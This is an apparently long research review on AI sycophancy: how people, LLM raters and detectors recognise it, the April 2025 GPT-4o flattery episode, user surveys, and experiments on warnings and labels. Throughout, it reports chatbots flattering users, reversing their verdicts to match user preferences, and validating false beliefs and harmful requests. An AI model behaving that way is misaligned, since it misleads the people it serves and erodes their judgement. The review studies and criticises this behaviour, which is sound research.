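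The readers noticed a very large difference in uncritical agreement, but those who saw more of it trusted and liked the chatbot about as much as those who saw less. They may have thought some of the agreement was deserved. They trusted the chatbot less when it seemed obsequious and more when it seemed excited.

These readers also had an easier task than users do. They were comparing chatbots built to differ, and the questionnaire drew their attention to the behaviour. None of the praise was about them, so they were more like the observers in Vonk's research than the people being flattered. Most of the questions tested whether they noticed the behaviour, not what they attributed it to.

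The contrast between the two chatbots was weaker in personal conversations than in moral ones, mainly because even the less sycophantic chatbot seemed fairly uncritical in personal conversations (3.04, compared with 2.39 in moral ones). A chatbot told to hold back may still sound as if it agrees with someone who is upset.

### Rating ordinary replies

Sycophancy is harder to rate in assistants that nobody has pushed to an extreme. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* labelled 300 replies according to whether each one suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. The question was simple and the annotators were the paper's own authors, but on average they agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time.

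*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gave its annotators a more demanding task. They could call a reply sycophantic only if they found a cue from the user, a shift in the reply towards that cue, and a resulting loss of quality. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, agreed on 86.1% of paired judgements about 48 interactions. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue at all.

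Judging the degree of sycophancy seems to be even harder. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, human raters agreed moderately on whether a reply was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that readers can detect differences of degree. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest or how much money to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and a version instructed to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely. A language model rated the transcripts, and research assistants' ratings correlated strongly with the model's, even among conversations with the same version.

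Experts who agree that sycophancy is a problem can still disagree about which assistant has it. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% of experts considered it a significant problem in current systems. But the researchers also point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark based on users' factual rebuttals and the least on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy. An outside reader's accuracy therefore depends on which of these behaviours counts as sycophancy.

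### Detectors that respond to manner

Researchers increasingly leave this rating to language models, which can read thousands of conversations. Rehani and colleagues had three models apply their scale, and the models' ratings separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people's had, with d between 4.47 and 5.09. The models' ratings of excitement also differed hugely between the two kinds (3.56 to 3.72), while human readers' ratings had differed modestly. The models may have been more sensitive than people, or they may have scored every facet to match one overall impression.

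An automatic rater can also misclassify courtesy as deference. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied *conversational receptiveness*, which means showing willingness to engage with someone's view while remaining free to reject it. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other person's perspective, hedges and looks for common ground. Common tests of social sycophancy penalize an assistant for much the same features.

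The researchers took Reddit comments telling people they had behaved badly and had a language model rewrite them more receptively. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored substantially higher on the tests for sycophancy. Across human and AI replies that told users they were in the wrong, receptiveness and sycophancy scores correlated at 0.64.

Such tests can also miss sycophantic answers. In an example from Isley and colleagues, a user who likes a poem asks for an opinion, and a model that would otherwise have judged the poem unfavorably answers only "I like the poem." This sycophantic answer contains no acknowledgement or hedging for a detector to find.

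Human readers may also mistake warmth for agreement. Rehani's participants saw more empathy in chatbots they thought agreed uncritically (a correlation of 0.34 in both samples). But the sycophantic chatbots may really have been warmer, which would also explain the correlation.

### How much one reply gives away

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, defined sycophancy by a change in the model's verdict, which avoided the problem of judging it by manner. In a *preference-induced stance reversal*, a model that consistently holds one opinion switches to the opposite one because the user prefers it, even though the user has given no new argument or information.

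To collect examples, the researchers wrote 600 everyday topics with no settled answer and asked 17 models, 30 times each, whether each one was good or bad. They kept a topic for a model only if it gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then, in new conversations, the user stated the opposite preference. A reply counted as sycophantic if the model reversed its verdict and non-sycophantic if it didn't. For instance, a model that had called cleaning up after pets good was sycophantic if it now called it bad. This procedure, which is similar to the two-sided test, produced 290,460 labelled replies. Reversal rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

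The researchers then gave detectors the reply alone, without the user's message or the model's usual opinion. The best detector was a small language model they had trained on labelled examples. On average, it scored a sycophantic reply higher than a non-sycophantic one 70.1% of the time, and its yes-or-no verdicts were right 64.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on both measures. Two general-purpose models without this training scored 59.0% and 53.6% on the first measure, but both were small and old, and current ones might do better. Replies from one recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were almost impossible for any detector to classify.

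A warning based on such a detector would usually be a false alarm. On replies from OpenAI's GPT models, the best yes-or-no accuracy was 62.3%, and these models reversed their opinion about 12% of the time. If the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of reply, the probability that a flagged reply is sycophantic is

(0.12 × 0.623) ÷ (0.12 × 0.623 + 0.88 × 0.377) ≈ 0.18.

More than four in five warnings would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

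A single reply probably contains more information than these detectors extracted. When the researchers pooled training examples from nine open models, their best method reached 79.5% on GPT models it had not been trained on. They also made the task harder by telling the models not to open by mentioning the user or the user's preference. Ordinary assistants don't have this instruction, and an opening like "I like your choice" would help a human reader.

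Some of the errors may be unavoidable, however. A model might call something good in 80% of its replies and bad in the other 20% even when the user has stated no preference. If one of those negative replies happens to match a preference the user has stated, it counts as sycophantic, though the model might have written it anyway. Such chance reversals would make up a larger share of all reversals in models that seldom reverse. That could partly explain why detectors did worse on those models, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that heavily sycophantic models are easier to detect because they flatter in a more formulaic way.

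Detectors may also have used unusual opinions as a clue. Hardly anyone thinks it is bad to clean up after a pet, so a reply expressing that view is suspicious however it is worded. A detector could not use this clue on a reply about whether a woman's brother was selfish, because there is no usual opinion to compare it with.

The detectors' 70% can't be compared directly with the 95% for Rehani's readers because the tasks were different. The readers saw whole conversations, including what the user had said, and reported whether the chatbot agreed. The detectors saw only one reply and had to infer whether the model would have answered another user differently. Jiang and colleagues didn't give people this second task, so it is unknown whether they would do better. The results do suggest that judging whether a reply depends on the user is much harder than noticing agreement, even for a program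 trained on thousands of labelled examples.

### The same conversation, judged by the user and by a stranger

Rehani's readers easily recognised sycophancy, while participants in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* talked to agreeing chatbots themselves and considered them unbiased. The two groups answered different questions, so this comparison doesn't show that taking part in a conversation makes people miss sycophancy. A reader who thought the user was right could call a chatbot both uncritical and unbiased.

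The debugging study by Bo and colleagues is closer to a fair comparison, because the outside expert and the students judged the same two chatbots. The expert saw the difference far more often than the students did. But unlike the students, the expert could compare answers to identical questions and knew to look for validation.

A small study of empathy found a similar gap. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) spent six weeks testing three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot that differed only in how much empathy they expressed. The 13 participants, who used all three, often struggled to tell them apart, though the researchers could highlight the empathetic phrases in extracts from one person's chats. The researchers knew what they had built and could compare transcripts side by side, while participants had to remember how an earlier version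 had talked.

Taking part in a conversation can also be an advantage. In the Turing test experiments in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who questioned a hidden partner correctly judged whether it was human 64.8% of the time. GPT-4, reading transcripts of those conversations, was right 36.4% of the time. Someone reading a transcript can't ask the question that would settle the matter, as a participant can. Chatbot users have the same advantage if they think to present the other side and see whether the chatbot agrees with that too.

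Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers didn't ask about agreement, so participants may have recognised the sycophancy unprompted or may simply have found the advice thin.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask users and strangers the same questions about the same conversations. Rehani and colleagues called for such a comparison, but no published experiment on sycophancy appears to have made it. Good questions would be whether the assistant agreed with the user, whether it was objective, and whether it would have told the other person in the dispute that they were right. Researchers could check the last answer by giving the assistant the other person's account.

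It would help to have users reread their chats a week later, and to recruit some strangers who share the user's opinion and some who oppose it. The likely explanations then predict different results:

| Why the user missed the sycophancy | The user, rereading later | Strangers who share her opinion | Strangers who oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was busy with the conversation | Notices it | Notice it | Notice it |
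| The praise was about her | Still misses it | Notice it | Notice it |
| She takes her own opinion to be the neutral one | Still calls the assistant objective | Call it objective | Call it biased |
| The transcript contains too little evidence | Can't predict the reply to the other side | Can't predict it either | Can't predict it either |

The experiment would need only about 90 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations, if each user's rating is paired with a stranger's rating of the same chat.

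## What users of deployed chatbots have noticed

People who use a chatbot at home or at work are seldom surveyed about it, so those who complain that it agrees too much have usually noticed this without a researcher's prompting. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied what such people write on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They used 73 search terms from research papers to collect 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the second half of 2025.

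### How users caught it

Many of these users recognised sycophancy by its stock praise. ChatGPT opened its replies with phrases like "Absolutely phenomenal question" and closed them with offers of further help. These phrases are visible in the reply itself, but they are evidence of flattery and only indirect evidence that the chatbot is simply agreeing with the user. One user had learned to skip past the compliments to the content, though the content could also be slanted.

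Other users tested ChatGPT on subjects they already knew. Someone building a startup deliberately gave it weak business ideas, and it supported every one. This test is quick, but it can't distinguish flattery from incompetence, because a chatbot that understood little about business might praise a bad plan no matter who proposed it.

Some people compared ChatGPT with search engines, books, its own earlier versions or rival chatbots. They reported that Claude or Gemini criticised things that ChatGPT had praised. One user recommended always checking at least three independent sources. Rival chatbots are not fully independent, though, because developers train them in similar ways, and the harsher of two reviews isn't necessarily more accurate.

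Users also noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself when they reworded a question. One had seen it reverse its answers about dental care, medicine and cars. Rewording a question is close to the two-sided test, provided it changes only what the user seems to want to hear. Another user's example doesn't meet that condition. This user said ChatGPT gives an alarming answer when someone asks whether bananas are an allergen and mentions feeling unwell after eating one, but a balanced answer to a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. A good doctor would also answer these questions differently, because feeling unwell is relevant evidence.

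Except for spotting stock praise, all these methods need information from outside the reply: the user's own knowledge, another source or a second answer. Many people don't look for it. *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain by the security company F-Secure, found that 35.5% of users rarely or never check replies that sound confident.

### People who don't post

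The forum posts show that some people detect sycophancy, and how they do it, but not how common detection is, because people who didn't notice sycophancy had no reason to post about it. The posts and comments came from 54,014 users, equivalent to about 0.5% of the forum's membership. Many of these users were probably discussing something else, since the search terms included "letter", "press" and "conversation".

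This also makes the study's percentages hard to interpret. Using word lists, Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.46% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. These estimates are rough, but the comments clearly show that some people recognise a chatbot's agreeableness and value it. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) found the same division among LGBTQ+ people asked about using chatbots for personal advice. Some called chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me", while others appreciated the validation, often because they had no comparable support from people.

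The researchers also could not check whether the complaints were justified, because they saw the posts but not the conversations behind them. A user might call ChatGPT a yes-man even if it had agreed with her because her ideas were good.

Some posters had learned about sycophancy from other people, as truth-default theory would predict. One had been sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT was so encouraging, but lost that confidence when many people realised that the chatbot tended to please its users. All the posts date from after April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made sycophancy a news story.

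### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and recent data.

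One of OpenAI's changes added a reward signal, or training score, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new version in several ways, including an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one.

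| Check | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some found its behaviour slightly "off", and some worried about its tone and style |

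OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had not explicitly asked testers to check for it. The testers had vague doubts about the update, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI chose to launch it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, and users who noticed it had received no advance warning from the company.

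Users quickly noticed ChatGPT's flattery. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes user reports that it had begun telling people how smart and wonderful they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on X that "It glazes too much" ("glazes" is slang for "flatters"). In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained of absurd praise and quoted the line "You are divine and chosen". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. The blogger Willison (2025) called the episode a big story and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

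By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when user tests looked good.

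According to OpenAI's second account, the model did more than compliment users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users would find these faults harder to recognise than compliments, since someone who is furious with her brother will probably think a reply that supports her anger is reasonable.

### Why people noticed this time

Extreme praise doesn't put every user off, though few people would mistake "You are divine" for honest feedback. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The study looked specifically at people whose conversations had become delusional, so it shows only that some users keep talking to a chatbot that praises them this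 much.

The change was also sudden, so regular users could compare ChatGPT with how it had talked to them a week earlier. The expert testers could also compare, and some of them sensed a difference in tone without identifying it as sycophancy. However, memories of earlier versions are not always reliable. One Reddit user recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic. That is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account, unless the user meant a version from before the update.

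Public posts also let users compare what ChatGPT told different people, which they couldn't do from a single chat. A woman may be inclined to believe ChatGPT when it calls her a genius, but probably less so after she finds that it has told hundreds of strangers the same thing.

OpenAI's A/B test offers a clue about which of these explanations matters most. Its participants had also moved suddenly from a familiar version to the more sycophantic one, but OpenAI's measurements suggested that they liked it. Unlike users after the launch, they could not read thousands of other people's complaints. This suggests that comparing experiences with other users is important, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI recorded ratings and usage and did not ask participants about flattery.

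The number of users may explain the rest. Suppose that only one user in 100,000 dislikes a change enough to complain publicly. With 500 million weekly users, that produces

500,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 5,000 complaints,

which is plenty for a scandal. A test with 50,000 users would produce half a complaint on average. These rates are invented, and OpenAI does not give the size of its test, but they show that a loud public reaction is compatible with nearly everyone noticing nothing, or not minding.

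### Asking users directly

Surveys also reach people who would never post a complaint. Wang Pinzhi (王品芝, 2026), in *超七成受访者曾被AI“哄”得很舒服* ("More than seven in ten respondents have been pleasantly flattered by AI"), reported a survey of 1,334 people by the newspaper China Youth Daily. AI had at some time flattered or humoured 74.8% of them into feeling good, including 27.1% who often felt this way. They had encountered several kinds of sycophancy:

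| What the AI did | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Praised their opinion as completely right or insightful | 50.6% |
| Admitted a mistake and changed its answer as soon as they questioned it | 45.7% |
| Praised their work or ideas lavishly and avoided criticism | 37.0% |
| Went along with something clearly wrong | 24.9% |
| Approved too strongly without sufficient grounds | 11.5% |

Most of these respondents evidently know that chatbots flatter people. But the survey is a poor guide to what users of all ages would notice unprompted, because its questions introduced the idea of flattery and about 93% of respondents were born in 1980 or later. Remembering that AI has been flattering at some time is also much easier than recognising it during a particular conversation.

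One person interviewed for the article ran the two-sided test on her own initiative. After a quarrel with her boyfriend, she asked an AI to judge it, and it answered that his behaviour was the problem. She wondered whether she had also been at fault, so she asked again from his point of view, and the AI took his side. She thought its criticism of her was plausible but full of misunderstandings. An AI repeatedly assured another interviewee that she was right in a disagreement at work. She learned otherwise when her colleague's method turned out to be more practical.

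The survey also asked whether talking to AI makes people surer that they are right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. 45.7% of respondents agreed, 25.6% disagreed and the rest were unsure. The question was about people in general, so it didn't measure whether respondents thought this had happened to them or only to others, a difference that psychologists call the third-person effect. The survey therefore doesn't test Jurafsky's suggestion that users know about the flattery but miss its effect on them. Anat Perry, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the study by Cheng and colleagues, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She said that subtle sycophantic comments make people feel good and that "we're not really aware of these dangers".

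### Sycophancy that users live with

Developers' measurements of sycophancy in ordinary use give some idea of how much there is for users to notice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. A program classified 9% of these as sycophantic. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. One common fault was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

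Objecting to Claude's answers may make sycophancy more likely. The rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back against what Claude had written, compared with 9% in the others. A user who wins an argument with Claude could easily conclude that her case was stronger, when Claude had only given way.

These figures depend on how accurately the program, itself a Claude model, classified the transcripts. Anthropic checked only a small subset of the classifications by hand, and automatic raters can mistake courtesy for deference. If the 25% figure is roughly right, it falls within the range that was riskiest for users in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, though Anthropic counted conversations and the simulations counted single replies.

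Newer models may be less sycophantic, which would leave users with less sycophancy to notice. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic made the tests hard by having the new models continue real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. OpenAI also reported less sycophancy in an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, but the announcement it quotes contains no figure.

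Users' ratings suggest that they don't recognise much of the agreement that remains. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave more favourable ratings than average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had validated conspiracy theories and other elaborate false beliefs. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, yet most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

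By contrast, many users who sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written for them regretted it at once, with comments like "it wasn't me". Conversations of this type received much lower ratings than average. These users had often learned from another person's reaction that something was wrong, while those who had adopted a false belief might get no such correction.

However, the method partly creates this contrast. The researchers could identify harm from a message only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and people who mention harm are unlikely to give a thumbs up. Someone who later gave up a false belief might never have returned to the chat to say so.

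### Whether a change is easier to notice

People probably notice a large, sudden change in an assistant more readily than a steady level of agreement. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, but the public outcry came within days of an abrupt increase. The Chinese survey also fits this explanation, since far more respondents had seen an AI reverse its answer when they questioned it (45.7%) than had seen it approve of something without sufficient grounds (11.5%). Users can spot a reversal by comparing the two answers, but they can recognise groundless approval only if they know what the grounds should have been. Reversals may also be more common.

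People do not always notice a change in how a chatbot behaves. Many people in the debugging and exercise-coaching studies could not say how the chatbots they had used differed. Those chatbots differed less obviously than the two versions of GPT-4o, and each person used them alone.

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observes that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone, accuracy or memory can provoke a backlash. Users may still not notice a chatbot agreeing with them more if the change is gradual, as it often is over a long conversation.

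No study has directly compared how well users notice a sudden change to sycophancy with how well they notice steady agreement. A developer could do so by giving one group of volunteers a sycophantic assistant from the start, and giving another group a more candid assistant for a month before switching them to the sycophantic one. The developer could then ask both groups whether the assistant would have agreed with them if they had taken the opposite view.

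The second group might notice the switch without knowing which version to trust. People judge a new version against the one they are used to. Noshin and colleagues found that users complain about cold replies as well as flattering ones. To someone who has only used a sycophantic assistant, agreement will seem normal, and a more honest replacement may seem unfriendly.

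## Whether people discount agreement, with and without a warning

People can suspect that an assistant is flattering them and still be swayed, so their ratings of it are a poor guide to how much they discount what it says. To measure discounting, researchers have to look at what people believe and decide after talking to an agreeable assistant, with and without a warning.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

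An assistant can make users overconfident without complimenting them or telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes an assistant that looks for examples that fit what the user has just said. Users who take these examples for a fair sample will grow more and more certain, even though the examples depended on their opinion rather than on the facts.

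For example, suppose a woman is 60% sure that a company treats its staff badly, and asks an assistant for a news report about it. Suppose also that 80% of reports about bad employers are unfavourable, compared with 20% of reports about good ones. By Bayes' rule, an unfavourable report raises her confidence to 86% and a favourable one lowers it to 27%.

If the company is in fact a good employer and the assistant picks a report at random, her confidence will on average fall to

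0.20 × 86% + 0.80 × 27% ≈ 39%,

so the evidence tends to lead her towards the truth. A sycophantic assistant picks a report as though the opinion she has just expressed were correct. Batista and Griffiths assume that people express each opinion as often as they believe it, so she voices her suspicion 60% of the time. She then sees an unfavourable report with probability 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56, and her confidence afterwards averages

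0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27% ≈ 60%,

which is where it started, whatever the company is like. No individual user stays at 60%, though. After one report she is at 86% or 27%, and if she keeps expressing the same opinion, further reports will push her towards certainty in it. A user who always expresses the opinion she finds more likely does worse still, because her average rises to 74% after a single report.

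Her only mistake is to assume that the assistant chose fairly. If she knew how it chose, she could ignore the reports and stay at 60%.

Batista and Griffiths tested whether people make this mistake, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people who see 2-4-6 may think of narrower rules, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The study used five versions of the chatbot, each with a different way of choosing sequences.

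| The chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Take even numbers from a random list, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| Choose even numbers that contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically (nothing about sequences) | 11.8% |
| Choose even numbers that fit the guess | 8.4% |
| Run the puzzle (no other instructions) | 5.9% |

Participants found the rule five times as often with random sequences as with the chatbot that had no special instructions. That chatbot's users became 5.4 points more confident between the first and last rounds, although about 94% of them ended with a wrong answer. Confidence rose by 9.5 points when the chatbot was instructed to fit sequences to the participant's guess. It fell by 20.6 points when the chatbot contradicted the guess, and by 56.8 points when the sequences were random.

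Contradicting participants helped them less than showing them a fair sample. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "even numbers in ascending order", so a participant could move from one wrong rule to another. A random set of even numbers would usually rule out both. Making an assistant always disagree is therefore a poor remedy for sycophancy, because it would still choose its evidence based on what the user said.

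Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of sequences. People who used the validating chatbot did better than those who used the chatbot without special instructions, but the difference could be due to chance. Similarly, in Rathje's experiments, one-sided facts made political attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation pleasant.

More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, perhaps because the puzzle was more frustrating. About a sixth of the random group gave no final confidence rating. Even if all of them had dropped out and would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%. A more serious limitation is that participants had no reason to suspect the chatbot, since they were playing a short, low-stakes game and could reasonably assume that it chose fairly. Batista and Griffiths don't report whether anyone noticed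 otherwise, so their results show how people respond when they aren't suspicious.

### Decisions made with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* seems to point the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of their 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

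The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. This level is fairly typical, since all 54 other models the researchers checked also gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones.

The researchers measured *polarisation* as the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. When people decided alone, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed it to 0.81, with both sides moving towards the middle. After people talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from when they decided alone. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people's answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

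Few specialists expected this. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

The most likely reason for the narrowing is that 38% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning. Someone inclined to give a stranger half her money has probably already thought of reasons to do so, and one good reason against it may affect her more than several she already knew. In Batista and Griffiths's puzzle, by contrast, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, and a participant could solve the puzzle only if some of them conflicted with her guess.

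Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants may also have discounted the chatbot's agreeableness, as an employer discounts high marks from a school where everyone gets them. They didn't test this directly, and some of their other results suggest that any discounting was incomplete. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed nearly all of the ordinary version's moderating effect, a change of 0.18 standard deviations in people's decisions, yet users rated the more sycophantic version only 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. It also left them more certain that they had chosen well than the ordinary version did, although it seems to have improved their accuracy less.

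Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI moved towards the middle about as much as everyone else. People who used AI at least weekly moved further than less frequent users. They may have been better at getting useful information from the chatbot, which is a different skill from recognising when it is just agreeing with them.

Participants also guessed what other people had chosen, with a bonus for accuracy. Among those who decided alone, people leaning in opposite directions made different guesses, and talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the difference by 0.11 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that participants took the chat as informative about other people's choices. If so, participants did not think the chatbot was only repeating their own views, and they were partly right, because it raised a fair number of opposing considerations. But people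 often assume that others are like them, so a participant whose own choice had moved towards the middle might have moved her guess too, without concluding anything about the chatbot.

These results are good evidence that a moderately sycophantic chatbot can leave people better informed than they would be without one. They are weaker evidence about quarrels, where users have more at stake and the chatbot has only their account. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity or self-image.

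### A warning above the chat

In the warning-label experiment, unlike those two, Ibrahim and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot tended to agree with people. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an approving chatbot like the one in Cheng's live chats. One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout. The second group's banner stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The third group's added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's included that warning and a statement that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

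Labeling the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on any measure, although recent legislative proposals focus on this kind of label. Both explicit warnings made users trust the chatbot less, rate it as less objective and become less likely to return to it. The effect on perceived objectivity was very small (d = −0.11 for each warning). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw either warning would rate the chatbot as less objective than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

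People who saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot tends to agree with users still thought it almost as objective as people who saw no banner did. Some may have ignored the banner. Others may have accepted that the chatbot could agree with people who were wrong, but concluded that they themselves were right.

The warnings had no reliable effect on how much users felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the conflict. Such a result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one, and Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance how to tell these apart. They chose d = 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting and recruited about 700 people per group so that they would probably find an effect of that size. They would conclude that a warning did nothing meaningful only if all plausible values for its effect in the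 helpful direction were below 0.15.

| Outcome | Warning | Estimated effect (d) | Plausible range (95%) | Excludes a helpful effect of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | Agreement | −0.08 | −0.19 to 0.03 | No |
| Feeling in the right | Agreement and harms | −0.09 | −0.20 to 0.02 | No |
| Willingness to repair | Agreement | +0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| Willingness to repair | Agreement and harms | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

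A helpful warning would make people feel less in the right and more willing to repair the conflict. By the researchers' rule, only the last row shows that a warning had no meaningful effect. The other three don't rule out a modest benefit.

Warnings changed the chatbot's perceived objectivity by −0.11 and users' feeling of being in the right by −0.08 or −0.09. Only the first result is statistically significant, but all are nearly the same size, so they show only a slight contrast between what users think of the chatbot and how much it influences them, which is the contrast drawn in the paper's title. The contrast is more convincing for willingness to repair, where the effect of the more severe warning was almost exactly zero.

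It is hard to say what share of the chatbot's influence the warnings removed, because every participant used the sycophantic version. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would be ordinary on a seven-point scale, the more severe warning lowered participants' sense of being in the right by roughly 0.13 points, or by 0.30 at the favourable end of the estimate's range. In the earlier live chats by Cheng's group, ratings differed by 1.03 points between approval and condemnation, and perhaps half of that difference came from approval. The warning would then have undone about a quarter of the effect of approval, and at best a little over half. Most of the influence probably remained, but this experiment can't establish that nearly all of it did.

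Warning labels also did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, who cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), by Marvel and Ju. In persuasion research, inoculation means preparing people in advance to recognise and resist a manipulative message.

### Labels that identify the author

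A label saying AI wrote a message gives readers less to act on than a warning about sycophancy. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told others that a human policy expert did, and named no author for the rest.

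The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. In the two groups told that either an AI or a person had written the message, 92% of participants believed the label. But the AI label changed persuasion by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a plausible range from −1.73 to 1.96. Persuasion was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label. Neither difference was significant. Older participants, however, were less persuaded when they thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a person had.

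Cheng and colleagues likewise found that labeling the adviser as a human or an AI did not significantly change how much approval swayed people. The label in Gallegos's study also called the AI an expert, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. Readers who judged the messages on their merits had no reason to reject them because of who wrote them.

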